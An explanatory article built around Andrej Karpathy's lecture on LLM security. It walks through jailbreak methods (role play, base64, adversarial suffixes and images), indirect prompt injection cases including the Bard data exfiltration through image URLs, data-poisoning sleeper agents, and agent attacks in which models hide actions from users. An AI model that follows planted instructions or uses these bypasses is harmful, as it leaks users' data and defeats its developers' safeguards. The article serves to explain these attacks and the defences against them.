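# Andrej Karpathy on the security of large language models: jailbreaks, prompt injection and data poisoning

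## What did Karpathy say about LLM security in 2023?

Andrej Karpathy is an AI researcher who has spent much of his career teaching how neural networks work. In November 2023 he published a one-hour video lecture, *[1hr Talk] Intro to Large Language Models*, about the technology behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. The last part, just under fourteen minutes long, covers security, or how an attacker can get a large language model (LLM) to do things that its makers or users do not want. Karpathy showed examples of jailbreaks, prompt injection and data poisoning, and he expected attackers and defenders to keep responding to each other, as they do in the rest of computer security.

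Karpathy was a founding member of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. From 2017 to 2022 he was Director of AI at Tesla, where, according to his website, he led the Autopilot computer vision team. He was back at OpenAI when he made the video. He left in 2024 and, according to Fortune (2026), started an education company called Eureka Labs. In May 2026 he joined the pretraining team at Anthropic, which makes Claude, as Axios reported in *OpenAI co-founder Andrej Karpathy joins Anthropic*. OpenAI and Anthropic both make the kind of model he discusses, and the jailbreaks in the video get forbidden answers from both ChatGPT and Claude.

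### Where the video came from

Karpathy first gave the lecture as an unrecorded thirty-minute talk at the AI Security Summit, a three-day event that the data-labelling company Scale AI held that month at a resort in Park City, Utah. More than a hundred executives, investors and government officials came by invitation, according to Bloomberg's *China, Chips and Archery*, and the speakers included OpenAI's head of security, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer and the general who commanded the US Army Futures Command. The summit covered more than attacks on chatbots. Bloomberg describes talks on the AI arms race between the US and China and on the supply of chips, and one on how companies can secure their most powerful models.

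People who had heard the talk told Karpathy they liked it, so he recorded a longer version over Thanksgiving and put it on YouTube for a general audience. He called it "the busy person's intro" to LLMs. He spends three quarters of an hour on how the models work and where they are heading before he turns to the attacks, which are hard to understand without some of that background. He then gives jailbreaks and prompt injection about five minutes each, and data poisoning a little over two.

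### How the models work

An LLM predicts text. Given the words "cat sat on a", the network in Karpathy's example gives "mat" a probability of 97%. A program builds an answer by repeatedly picking a word according to such probabilities, adding it to the text and running the network again. Karpathy speaks of words for simplicity, but the actual units are tokens, short pieces of text stored as numbers.

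A large language model stores what it has learned in its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Llama 2 70B, the Meta model Karpathy used as his example, has 70 billion parameters in a 140-gigabyte file, and about 500 lines of code can run it. Engineers know every mathematical operation in such a network, but they don't know how the billions of parameters work together to produce a given answer, which is why Karpathy called LLMs "mostly inscrutable artifacts". In 2023, he said, people mostly had to test them from outside by giving them inputs and measuring the outputs. Such testing is a poor way to find a flaw that appears only with an input nobody thought to try.

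Training starts with pretraining, a long and expensive stage in which the network learns to predict text taken mostly from the internet. Karpathy said this took roughly 10 terabytes of text, 6,000 specialised processors, twelve days and $2 million for Llama 2 70B, and that the leading models at the time already needed ten times as much or more. Pretraining produces a base model, which continues documents and so may well respond to a question with more questions.

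Fine-tuning turns the base model into an assistant. The training procedure stays the same, but the data now consists of about 100,000 good conversations, written by people a company hires and instructs. The network learns to answer in the same style. An optional further stage trains it on people's choices between candidate answers. Refusal training is the part of fine-tuning that uses conversations in which an assistant declines a harmful request. It doesn't block access to the knowledge from pretraining. The model declines a request when the request is similar, by a measure the network has learned, to those it was trained to decline.

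Companies also use fine-tuning to fix a model. When an assistant gives a bad answer in use, someone writes the answer it should have given, and the company adds it to the data for the next round. In his *Intro to LLMs* slides, Karpathy (2023) puts this cycle at about a week, compared with about a year for pretraining.

The context window and tool use also matter for the attacks. The context window is the limited amount of text that a model can take into account at once. It has to contain any information that is not already in the parameters, including the conversation so far, files the user uploads and search results. When a model needs a tool, it writes special words that the surrounding program recognises. The program runs the search or calculation and adds the result to the window as text, and the model continues from there. In Karpathy's demonstration, ChatGPT looked up Scale AI's funding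 rounds through Bing, estimated the missing valuations with a calculator, wrote Python code to plot them and had an image generator draw an accompanying picture.

In notes he added beneath the video, Karpathy advised viewers to trust an LLM a bit more when it works from retrieved text than when it answers from memory. This is sensible advice about accuracy, but retrieved text also carries a security risk because it can include words that a stranger wrote for the model to read.

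### The LLM operating system

Karpathy combined these ideas in one diagram. He thought an LLM should be seen as "the kernel process of an emerging operating system", not as a chatbot or a word generator. The kernel is the core program of an operating system, which allocates memory and controls access to devices. In Karpathy's diagram, the context window corresponds to working memory (RAM), and the internet and stored files to the disk. The model moves relevant information in and out of its small context window, much as a kernel moves data between disk and memory. It uses calculators, Python interpreters and other ordinary software as tools, and takes in and produces sound and video as a computer does through its peripheral devices.

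Karpathy had suggested the analogy two months before the lecture, in a post of 28 September 2023 that Willison quotes in *13 items tagged “andrejkarpathy”*. He wrote that seeing LLMs as chatbots was like seeing early computers as calculators. He also wrote that concepts from computer security carry over to LLMs, so he had connected security to the analogy before the lecture.

Karpathy called the LLM the kernel when speaking, but his diagram labels it the CPU. The difference matters for stopping attacks because a processor carries out whatever instructions reach it, whereas a kernel can refuse requests. In a March 2026 reply on X, quoted in the essay *From Demon to OS*, Karpathy later separated the two roles. He made the LLM the processor, the agent (an LLM at work with tools) the kernel, and the "harness" (all the software around the model, with its policies) the operating system.

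Karpathy also said in passing in 2023 that the context window has an equivalent of "user space and kernel space". This separation is among the oldest protections in computing. The kernel runs in a privileged processor mode, with access to all of the memory and every device, while programs such as browsers and games run in a restricted mode. Microsoft's *User mode and kernel mode* explains that on Windows each ordinary program has private memory, so it cannot alter another program's data, and that it cannot reach the addresses reserved for the operating system. To open a file or send something over the network, a program has to request this from the kernel, which can deny the request. The hardware enforces the boundary regardless of what the program requests.

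Karpathy named this boundary without saying whether an LLM has one, and it is hard to say what in an LLM of 2023 would have matched it. The nearest candidate is the system message, the instructions that a developer places in the context window ahead of the user's words, but it is text in the same window as everything else. According to Schneier on Security's *The Promptware Kill Chain* (2026), the fundamental weakness is that an LLM takes in a system command, a user's email and a retrieved document as one stream, while traditional computers strictly separate code from data. In practice that separation is less than strict, since attackers have been smuggling code into traditional computers disguised as data for decades, but engineers have a boundary to repair when that happens.

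### From the new computer to its attackers

Karpathy's discussion of security followed directly from his comparison of large language models to an operating system. Earlier computers had security problems, he said, and the new kind would have problems "specific to large language models". He said he would give examples to demonstrate the "cat and mouse games" to come, in which someone finds an attack, the company patches it, and someone finds another. His argument was a fairly modest analogy. He predicted a contest, but not who would come out ahead or how much damage the attacks would do.

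The contest between attackers and defenders should widen as models improve, because new capabilities can give attackers new ways in. Karpathy's example was image input, which he called very useful for problem solving. Once models had it, researchers found that they could jailbreak them with a picture, so it was also "another attack surface". The same reasoning applies to most of the other parts in his diagram. A model that browses will read pages that strangers wrote, and a model that opens shared documents will read whatever their authors put in them.

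Karpathy's three kinds of attack reach the model in different ways. In a jailbreak, the user is the attacker and writes a request meant to get an answer that the model was trained to refuse. In Karpathy's opening example, the user succeeds by having ChatGPT play a dead grandmother. In prompt injection, the attacker writes something that the model reads on a user's behalf, such as a web page that turns up in a search. The model mistakes text planted in the page for new instructions and follows them, which makes the user the victim.

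A user types a jailbreak into the prompt, and a prompt injection is hidden in material the model reads, but data poisoning happens earlier, while the model is being trained. Companies train on text from across the internet, and somebody who controls some of that text could plant a trigger phrase that makes the finished model misbehave whenever the phrase appears. The slides call this a "sleeper agent" attack, after the brainwashed spies in movies.

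Karpathy did not spell out this division, but his examples fall into it, and two that involve images show the difference between jailbreaks and prompt injection. Someone who attaches a specially prepared image of a panda to a harmful request is jailbreaking the model. Someone who pastes in an image without noticing the faint writing on it, and receives an advertisement in reply, has run into a prompt injection. The user supplies the image in both cases, and the difference is whether the user knows what it contains. Other writers draw the line differently. Schneier on Security also counts a malicious prompt that an attacker types in directly as prompt injection, and calls the hidden kind "indirect". Karpathy's examples of prompt injection are all indirect.

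### How far he committed himself

Karpathy's closing remarks on the subject lasted about 45 seconds and were mostly qualifications. He said that people had developed, published and incorporated defences against all of these attacks, and that many of the attacks he had shown "might not work anymore" because companies patch them over time. He was more guarded about data poisoning. He knew of demonstrations for fine-tuning but no convincing one for pretraining, though he thought an attack on pretraining was possible in principle and worth studying.

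He had also covered only "maybe three different types" of attack out of a large variety. The last security slide names several others, including the extraction of private data, denial of service (swamping a system until it stops responding) and theft of the model itself. It also refers to a list by OWASP, a non-profit that catalogues weaknesses in software. Willison (2023), a software developer who recommended the video on his blog that week, called the security section comprehensive, though Karpathy had not claimed that it was.

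Eleven minutes before his reassurance about patches, Karpathy had set out to explain why jailbreaks are "so difficult to prevent in principle". He described only a few defences in that section of the video. He thought refusal examples in more languages would help but would leave many other ways to encode a request. Training a model to refuse one particular jailbreak text would not stop researchers from generating a new one. A Google rule restricting where images could load from had blocked one route for stealing data, until attackers got around it. His two views are compatible because a company may patch every example in the video and still be vulnerable to the next attack of the same kind.

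## Why do jailbreaks work, and have the ones he showed been fixed?

Karpathy's four jailbreaks get past refusal training in different ways. A person can devise a role play or put a request into an unusual encoding, while the nonsense text and the noisy picture of a panda came from computer searches. Developers have since blocked many specific tricks. Experts now need hours instead of minutes to break some of the best-defended models, but nobody has found a defence that rules out jailbreaks.

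### Role play

ChatGPT refused when a user asked it directly how to make napalm, but it answered when the user had it play a dead grandmother who used to talk at bedtime about her job at a napalm factory. In *[1hr Talk] Intro to Large Language Models*, Karpathy said this worked because the request was make-believe, so nobody in the story was going to make napalm and the model was only helping with the story.

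*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023), one of three papers named on Karpathy's jailbreak slides, gives a fuller explanation. Developers train an assistant to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. A jailbreak can bring these aims into conflict, which the paper calls "competing objectives". A detailed role gives the model many harmless-looking instructions, and training has discouraged it from refusing those. Once it has started to answer in character, a sudden refusal would also be an unlikely continuation of the text.

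They checked this explanation by changing the instructions inside an attack. One attack, mainly a set of rules about how to word the answer, worked on 25% of their test requests to GPT-4. When they reversed the rules, it worked on none. The reversed version was just as long and about as odd, so the content of the instructions mattered.

Role-play attacks have proved fairly easy to train against. Anthropic appears to have taught Claude v1.3, announced in April 2023, seven months before Karpathy's video, to refuse harmful role play. The role-play attack that worked best on GPT-4, with a success rate of 75%, never worked on Claude. The fix was crude, since Claude also refused a harmless request when it came inside one of these role plays. For every harmful request in the main test set, at least one of the other attacks still got Claude to answer.

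### Base64 and refusals in English

Base64 is a way of writing any data using 64 ordinary characters, so that systems built for text can carry it. A computer stores the word "cat" as three bytes, or 24 binary digits. Base64 divides these digits into four groups of six and writes one character for each group, which gives "Y2F0". Anyone can reverse the steps, so Base64 doesn't keep the data secret, even though the result looks like a code.

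In Karpathy's example, Claude refused to name the tools for cutting down a stop sign, then named them when asked the same question in base64. Models can read base64 because the internet contains a lot of it, but the conversations that teach them to refuse were mostly in English. Karpathy concluded that Claude had learned to refuse harmful requests only in English.

This is close to the second cause in *Jailbroken*, "mismatched generalization". Pretraining covers far more kinds of text than refusal training does, so a model learns abilities that its refusals don't extend to. Wei and colleagues apply the idea more widely than Karpathy did. Even a request in plain English can fall outside a model's refusal training if it asks for an unusual output format or an imitation of a particular website.

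Their measurements suggest that Karpathy somewhat overstated the gap, because refusal training still had some effect in base64, though a weaker one. They tried 30 methods on 32 harmful requests taken from OpenAI's and Anthropic's own safety testing. Simply encoding the request in base64 worked on 16% of them with GPT-4 and on 3%, or one request, with Claude v1.3. Claude refused 94% of the encoded requests, so most of its refusals did carry over from English. A more elaborate base64 attack worked on 34% of the requests with GPT-4 and 38% with Claude.

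The high success rates came from combining methods, which Karpathy also called very potent. The best combination worked on 94% of the requests with GPT-4, and another worked on 84% with Claude. An attacker who picked the best method for each request would have succeeded on all 32 with both models, and on at least 96% of a further 317 requests that the team had not looked at while designing the attacks. The team counted any on-topic answer as a success without grading its accuracy, so the figures measure how often the models failed to refuse, and some of the answers may have been of little use to an attacker.

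GPT-3.5 Turbo, a less capable model, mostly resisted the base64 attack because it couldn't decode the question. GPT-4 could decode it and sometimes answered. Wei and colleagues concluded that larger models would not solve the problem and might make it worse, because refusal training has to cover each new ability. They argued that safety mechanisms have to be as sophisticated as the model they protect. For example, a filter that can't decode base64 can't flag a harmful request written in it.

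### Suffixes and images found by search

In Karpathy's third example, ChatGPT refused to plan the destruction of humanity, then produced a plan when the request was followed by a string of odd words and symbols. Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, produced the string with a program that changed the text piece by piece and kept the changes that made the model more likely to begin its answer by agreeing. They looked for a single suffix that would work after many different requests.

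The search needs access to a model's parameters, so the team ran it on small models that anyone can download. It produced 99 of 100 harmful behaviours in one of these, Vicuna. The suffixes also worked on commercial models whose parameters the team had never seen, with success rates of up to 84% on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, 66% on Google's PaLM 2 and 2.1% on Claude. One likely reason they worked better on the GPT models is that Vicuna's makers had trained it on ChatGPT's answers, which made it a rough copy of one of the targets. Claude's chat website also appeared to have a filter that blocked some requests before they reached the model.

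The panda picture applies the same idea to images. In *Visual Adversarial Examples Jailbreak Aligned Large Language Models* (2023), Qi, Henderson and colleagues computed a faint pattern of noise that made a model more likely to produce a small collection of hateful sentences. To their surprise, the same picture also got the model to comply with requests unrelated to those sentences, including requests for help with violent crime.

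Such a search has many more options to try in an image than in text, because a program can change the colour of every pixel slightly but can only swap one token for another. By the team's count, a small image has about 10^362,507 possible versions, while a text that takes up the same space in the model has at most 10^128. The team's text attack used about twelve times as much computation as the image attack and worked less well. They warned that better search methods might narrow the gap, and Zou and colleagues published a stronger text attack shortly afterwards.

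The panda result is less alarming than it looked in the lecture. Qi and colleagues tested three open models, not ChatGPT or Claude, and the main one, MiniGPT-4, already complied with about half of the requests about violence and crime when they came with an unaltered panda image. Adding the faintest noise raised this to 80%. LLaVA is a more telling case because it used a version of Llama 2 that Meta had trained heavily to refuse. On a separate test designed to provoke toxic text, its share of toxic answers rose from 9% to 52%.

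Karpathy's second explanation, which he drew from these two attacks, is that after a company blocks one suffix or noise pattern, researchers can run the search again and find another. This problem is harder to fix than the one with base64. More varied refusal data should at least shrink the gap between what a model can read and what it will refuse, but researchers can still search the retrained model for attacks that work.

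Zou and colleagues left open whether a developer could make a model robust by repeatedly attacking it during training and teaching it the right response each time. The precedent from image recognition was discouraging. After about a decade of research, the best defences there were expensive, made the systems less accurate and usually stopped only narrow kinds of attack.

### Filters around the model

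Since 2023 some companies have put separate filters around the model instead of relying on refusal training alone. Zou and colleagues were also sceptical of filters. They wrote that such detectors had always failed in image recognition because an attacker could set out to beat the detector and the model together. Filters have worked better with language models than that history suggested.

Anthropic calls its filters constitutional classifiers. Its staff write a "constitution", a set of rules about what is and isn't allowed, and use it to generate many artificial examples. They then train smaller models on the examples to recognise forbidden content. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes a system in which one classifier checks what the user writes and another checks the answer as the model produces it. The second can stop many suffix attacks of the kind Karpathy showed, because a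 string of nonsense after a question may get the model to answer but doesn't disguise the answer.

According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, this first system cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4% in tests. It also required 23.7% more computation and raised the refusal rate for harmless requests by 0.38 percentage points. Anthropic had earlier described the increase in refusals as not statistically significant. When the company invited the public to break the system, participants found one "universal" jailbreak, a strategy that works on most questions in a field.

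Further testing found two kinds of weakness. Attackers could scatter a request across harmless-looking material, or get the model to disguise its answer so that a filter reading only the answer would not recognize what it meant. Such disguises also made the model's answers less accurate. When Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, tested Claude Opus 4 on difficult science questions, its accuracy fell from 74% to 49% under one attack and 32% under another. The difference between the two attacks worried them, because it suggested that someone could find a jailbreak that reduces accuracy less.

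The successor therefore checks question and answer together. It also adds a probe, a calculation that takes very little computing power and uses the numbers the protected model produces internally as it processes text. The probe screens every conversation and passes the suspicious ones, about 5.5% of traffic, to a classifier that needs more computation. Because the probe draws on the protected model's internal processing, it partly provides the match in sophistication that Wei and colleagues called for. In a month-long trial on real traffic, the system flagged 0.05% of requests, and Anthropic puts the extra computation at about 1%.

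People whom Anthropic paid to attack it spent an estimated 1,736 hours and made about 198,000 attempts. They found no universal jailbreak and one serious hole, an attack that got detailed answers to more than five of eight test questions. One success is too few to estimate a precise failure rate. According to a footnote in the paper, outside experts found universal jailbreaks for an earlier version, though they needed automated tools and a great deal of effort.

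Anthropic built and tested the filters only for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A question about stop signs falls outside that list, so whether Claude answers it still depends mainly on refusal training.

### What it takes to break a model now

The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, has the best outside evidence on how hard jailbreaking has become. The institute's experts attacked two leading models, released six months apart, with requests about biological misuse. They broke the first in ten minutes with a publicly known trick, but needed more than seven hours and had to invent a new attack to break the second. They expect a novice would need far longer.

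Two models are weak evidence of a trend, and the institute chose a field that companies defend unusually well. Its staff found it much easier to jailbreak models on other subjects, and basic, widely available tricks still worked on some recent models. A model's general ability had almost no relation to how well it resisted attack (R² = 0.097, where 1 would be a perfect fit). The strength of the safeguards seemed to depend mostly on how much work a company had put into them. This agrees with the prediction in *Jailbroken* that scale would not fix the problem.

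The differences between models were still large in the summer of 2026. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, the research organisation FAR.AI (2026) measured how much an attacker would have to spend to get reliable help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks from four leading models. Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro could each be broken for less than $300, while Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the attacks. FAR.AI also published a minimum standard for safeguards, built entirely from defences that developers already use. Much of the gap therefore comes from which defences companies choose to deploy.

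Patching is also possible only if the developer still runs the model. Users of an open model such as Llama 2 have their own copies. They can cheaply train the refusals away or switch off any filter, and the developer can't repair copies already downloaded. The same is true of the three models in the panda experiment.

The strongest evidence against a lasting fix is *The Attacker Moves Second* (October 2025), by Milad Nasr, Nicholas Carlini, who had both worked on the suffix paper, and their colleagues. They adapted their attacks to each of twelve published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection, and got past most of them more than 90% of the time. Most of the defences had stopped nearly every attack in their original published tests. A defence that stops a fixed list of known attacks may do little against an attacker who has studied it. Anthropic's 1,736 hours of testing are better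 evidence than a test against a fixed list, because the testers could adjust their attacks as they went, but the testing covers only the attacks they thought of.

All this supports Karpathy's expectation of a cat-and-mouse game, but jailbreaks are getting harder. Most people who could have copied the grandmother prompt from a website could not produce a jailbreak that takes an expert a day, so the added difficulty is a real gain even if it never guarantees safety. Nevertheless, by the end of 2025 the UK institute had found a universal jailbreak in every system it had tested. When Anthropic announced its newer filters, it acknowledged that no AI system on the market had perfectly robust defences. In November, its chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that whether someone can misuse an AI system for a cyberattack or a biological weapon depends on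 its developers' safeguards and how they test them.

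## How does prompt injection take over a model, and why do agents make it worse?

Prompt injection works because a model receives its user's request and a stranger's text as one stream of tokens, and can follow instructions in the stranger's text as if the user had given them. In a chatbot, the usual result is a bad answer. An agent can open private files and send messages, so the user can lose data or money. Developers can limit the damage by restricting what an agent may do after it reads a stranger's text, but nobody has found a way to make a model ignore every planted instruction.

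### An invisible advertisement and a false prize

Karpathy's first example of prompt injection in *[1hr Talk] Intro to Large Language Models* is an image that looks like a blank white square. When a user asked what it said, ChatGPT replied that it didn't know and mentioned a 10% off sale at Sephora. Riley Goodside, who shared the image in October 2023, had used off-white letters on a white background to write instructions telling the model to give that reply. The model could read the words even though the difference in shade is too small for people to see.

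The faint lettering hides the instructions from the user, but the attack would also work with visible text. *Multi-modal prompt injection image attacks against GPT-4V* (Willison, 2023) shows another image with plainly legible instructions to stop describing it and say hello, which GPT-4 did. Daniel Feldman tried a similar trick with a résumé, which The Decoder took as a sign of how real attacks might look.

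In the second example, someone asks Microsoft's Bing for the best films of 2022. Bing lists some, then says the user has won a $200 Amazon gift card and links to a fraudulent login page, because one of the web pages it read contained instructions to do so. Greshake, Endres and colleagues demonstrated the same kind of attack in *Not what you've signed up for* (2023), which introduced the term "indirect prompt injection". They put the instructions in an invisible comment in a page of their own, rather than on the public web, and opened it in Microsoft's browser, where Bing's chatbot could read whatever page was on the screen. Bing obeyed the instructions, but the test didn't measure how easily an attacker could get such a page into Bing's search results.

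The planted text specified what Bing should convince the user of, but not how. Without being told to, Bing urged the user to hurry because the offer would soon expire. The team also found that Bing would follow instructions on a page even when its filters would normally have blocked the same instructions if a user had typed them into the chat.

### How a shared document got data out of Bard

The third example is more serious because private data leaves the conversation. The security researcher Johann Rehberger found the flaw in September 2023, with help from Joseph Thacker and Kai Greshake, shortly after Google let its chatbot Bard read users' emails and documents. He described it in *Hacking Google Bard*, a post on his blog Embrace The Red.

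The attack starts with a Google Doc that contains instructions for Bard. An attacker can share it with people who never asked for it. When one of them asks Bard about the document, Bard receives the instructions to copy part of the conversation into the web address of an image and include that image in its answer.

This sends the data out because of how browsers display images. Bard wrote its answers in Markdown, a simple notation that the chat page turned into formatted text and pictures. To show a picture, the browser contacts the picture's address without waiting for a click. The address can carry extra text after the server's name, and whoever runs the server can read that text even if there is no picture there.

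Google's content security policy, a list of approved sources that the browser enforces, blocked this first route by stopping the page from loading images from Rehberger's own server. But the list included everything under google.com, where a Google service called Apps Script lets people run small programs they write. Rehberger wrote one that took the text in each request and saved it to a Google Doc he controlled. The browser allowed requests to the program because its address was on the list, so the data still reached him.

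Karpathy described the attack as an attempt to collect all the personal information that Bard could reach. In the demonstration, Rehberger used a document to request only the first twenty words of the conversation, and he needed ten tries and several worked examples to get Bard to put them in the right place.

Google confirmed on 19 October 2023, a month after Rehberger reported the problem, that it had fixed it, so the attack no longer worked by the time Karpathy recorded his video. The security policy hadn't changed and images still loaded. Rehberger guessed that Google had started to filter data out of image addresses. If so, the fix stopped data from leaking that way but left Bard as likely as before to follow instructions in a document. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, lists similar leaks in more than a dozen products between April 2023 and February 2025, including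 Slack and GitHub Copilot Chat, and says that companies nearly always fixed them by blocking the route the data took out.

### Control tokens and ordinary sentences

Some confusion between instructions and data comes from careless software, and programmers can remove it. The chat a model receives contains special tokens, each with a reserved number, that mark boundaries such as where the user's turn ends and the assistant's begins. In *SQL injection-like attack on LLMs with special tokens* (August 2024), Karpathy warned that the programs that convert text into tokens often look for these markers in the user's text as well. If a user types the characters that stand for a marker, the program inserts the real token. The model then receives a sequence unlike those in its training, with unpredictable results.

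He compared the flaw to SQL injection, an old attack on websites that paste a visitor's words into a database command. A visitor who types a fragment of SQL, the database's command language, can add their own command, such as one that deletes a table. In 2022, Willison named prompt injection after the same attack.

To prevent this, Karpathy said programs should add special tokens through separate code and never search for them in text. Willison (2024) tried a safer setting on the software for Phi-3, a small Microsoft model. By default, the software turned the typed marker for the assistant's turn into the single reserved number. With the setting on, it treated the marker as ordinary text and split it into six tokens. The fix is easy once a programmer knows about it, but Karpathy expected about half of the code in use to have bugs of this kind.

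No such setting exists for ordinary sentences. A request to forward an email consists of the same tokens whether the user types it or a stranger puts it in a web page. Developers can label the stranger's text and train the model to use the labels, but this only makes the model less likely to follow instructions in that text. Willison called the models "gullible" in 2023 and thought they had to stay that way, since following instructions is what makes them useful.

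In a passage quoted by Willison (2025), security expert Bruce Schneier argues that prompt injection "might be unsolvable in today's LLMs" because they have no mechanism for marking what a token is allowed to do. Attackers can copy the delimiters that developers put around untrusted text, claim a higher rank when developers rank instructions, and attack a second model brought in as a guard. This is a strong argument against expecting the model itself to guarantee security, though tests have found large differences in how easy models are to fool.

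### What changes when the model can act

The Bard leak required access to private data, exposure to text from a stranger and a way to communicate with the outside. Willison calls this combination the "lethal trifecta" and says an attacker can easily trick any agent with all three into handing over data. He advises users never to combine them. This advice is hard to follow because an email account alone comes close to providing all three: it is full of private messages, anyone can write to it, and it can send messages. Companies can patch their own products, but many users now connect tools from different makers to one agent, and no single company can fix the combination.

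Theft is only part of the risk. In a simulated email assistant that Greshake and colleagues built in 2023, one message got the model to forward that message to everyone in the user's address book, the way a computer worm spreads. In another test, the model saved a planted instruction in its long-term memory. In a new session, it behaved normally until the user asked about the previous conversation, then read the instruction and followed it again. According to Schneier on Security, an attacker can also use the hijacked model to find out which services it is connected to, research that makers of traditional malware usually have to do before they break in.

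Karpathy discussed the subject on 16 June 2025, the day Willison published his essay on the trifecta. According to Blockchain.News' *Prompt Injection Attacks in LLMs* (2025), he likened the situation to the "Wild West" and compared malicious prompts in web pages and tools to early computer viruses. He thought defences were undeveloped, such as antivirus software and the separation of kernel and user space, which he had mentioned only in passing in the 2023 lecture. According to Blockchain.News' *Local LLM Agents Security Risk* (2025), he said in a follow-up the same day that the risk was highest with agents that run on a person's own computer, such as Cursor and Claude Code. He considered ChatGPT's website safer, unless the user had connected ChatGPT to other services.

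### Moltbook and OpenClaw

Karpathy's enthusiasm and worry both grew in January 2026. OpenClaw, an open-source assistant by the Austrian developer Peter Steinberger, had become popular with people who wanted an agent to manage their calendars, email and messages. Moltbook was a new social network where such agents could post to each other. Karpathy called the activity there "the most incredible sci-fi takeoff-adjacent thing" he had seen recently, but Platformer's *Five ways of thinking about Moltbook* reported that the screenshots he was quoting were fake.

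In a longer and more careful follow-up post, he conceded that Moltbook was "a dumpster fire" but thought that a network of 150,000 fairly capable agents, each with its own data and tools, had no precedent. He didn't know whether it would lead to anything like the coordinated machines of science fiction, but he was certain that people were getting "a complete mess of a computer security nightmare at scale", as quoted in *Moltbook, a social network where AI agents hang together* (Ma, 2026). He had tried the system only in an isolated computing environment and wrote that "even then I was scared". He advised people not to run it on their own computers.

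The warning about Moltbook has held up better than the excitement about it. Roytburg (2026), in *Top AI leaders are begging people not to use Moltbook*, describes an investigation by the security firm Wiz, which found that about 17,000 people controlled the 1.5 million agents that Moltbook advertised. The site had no way to distinguish an agent from a person running a script. Wiz also found that anyone on the internet could read and alter the site's database, which held access keys for the agents. Unprotected databases are an old problem unrelated to language models, but an intruder could have used this one to insert instructions into posts that agents with access to people's files and passwords were reading. Moltbook fixed the flaw after Wiz reported it.

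Three weeks later Karpathy had bought a small computer to experiment with "Claws", his name for OpenClaw and its imitators. According to Willison's *Andrej Karpathy talks about "Claws"* (2026), he was "a bit sus'd" about running OpenClaw itself, but a smaller rival, NanoClaw, appealed to him. Its core has about 4,000 lines of code, few enough for him to read and check, and it runs everything in containers, closed-off environments that limit which files and connections a program can reach. According to a paraphrase of his post in gu-log's *Karpathy on the Claw Era* (2026), he worried about agents left open to the internet, malicious add-ons and other ways for attackers to run their own code. He was still interested in the technology, and in March Fortune (2026) quoted him as "trying to push it to the limit".

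His preferences make sense, but they deal mostly with ordinary software risks. Short code leaves less room for bugs, and a container protects the files outside it. Neither prevents the model from obeying instructions in an email. If the owner has given the agent a mailbox, an attacker can still target everything in it.

### Designing around a gullible model

Several defences are designed on the assumption that an attacker will sometimes fool the model. The simplest is to keep valuable things out of the model's reach. In August 2026 Rehberger advised people to run unattended coding agents in a container or virtual machine, restrict their network connections, monitor them and keep passwords and keys away from them. Willison agreed that this was the only safe way to run an agent that might attract an attacker. Rehberger was responding to a case in which a classifier supervising Claude let a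 malicious program start, then blocked Claude's command to stop it. The case was not strictly a prompt injection, but it showed why a second model is an unreliable guard.

An isolated agent that is allowed to send email can still leak data. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out that a planted instruction can have the agent put stolen data in a plausible message. A finer control has to check where the message's contents came from and who will receive it.

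*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*, by Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind and elsewhere, presents such a control, called CaMeL. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains it with a user who asks an assistant to send Bob a document he requested at a meeting. The meeting notes contain Bob's address and the document's name. In 2023, Willison had proposed dividing such work between two models. One sees only the user's request and makes the plan, and the other reads the notes but has no tools. Instructions planted in the notes then can't change the plan, but they can still make the second model return the attacker's address as Bob's.

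CaMeL has the planning model write its plan as a short computer program. Ordinary software runs the program and records where each piece of data came from. Because Bob's address came from the notes, the software treats it as untrusted and checks it against a policy before sending anything. The policy might allow the document to go to a known address but require the user's approval for an unknown one. This protection doesn't depend on either model recognising an attack, so Schneier's objection about tokens doesn't apply. *Applying Security Engineering to Prompt Injection Security* (Schneier on Security, 2025) said CaMeL seemed "like an important advance". Four months later, in remarks quoted by Willison (2025), Schneier still said there were "zero agentic AI systems" secure against these attacks.

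The CaMeL paper says prompt injection is "not fully solved". Somebody has to write and maintain the policies, and users who get too many approval requests may start approving everything. The design also protects actions better than answers. It might not have stopped Goodside's image, because that attack needed no tool and did its harm in the reply.

All such designs make agents less flexible. Willison (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, discusses a set of patterns designed to prevent an agent from taking on arbitrary tasks. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026) reviewed 41 works on defence and found that most could not support tasks in which the right action depends on what the agent reads along the way. People often give assistants such tasks, for example when they ask one to deal with whatever is in their inbox. Of the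 41, 33 also needed extra computation, and 18 of those relied heavily on another LLM.

### How often attacks still succeed

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a large public competition run by the security company Gray Swan AI. The co-authors include staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, whose models were tested, and of the British and American government institutes for AI security. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models. To win, they had to get an agent to do something harmful and hide it from the user. In one scenario, they had to get an agent that was checking for urgent emails to mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of its summary.

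Attacks succeeded against every model, from 0.5% of attempts on Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% on Gemini 2.5 Pro. These rates can understate the risk, since a determined attacker tries more than once. Participants found at least one working attack on Claude Opus 4.5 in 13 of 37 scenarios, and on Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37. But they could read the whole conversation beforehand and knew exactly which action to trigger, advantages that real attackers seldom have. Dziemian and colleagues therefore regard the rates as an upper bound for single-turn attacks.

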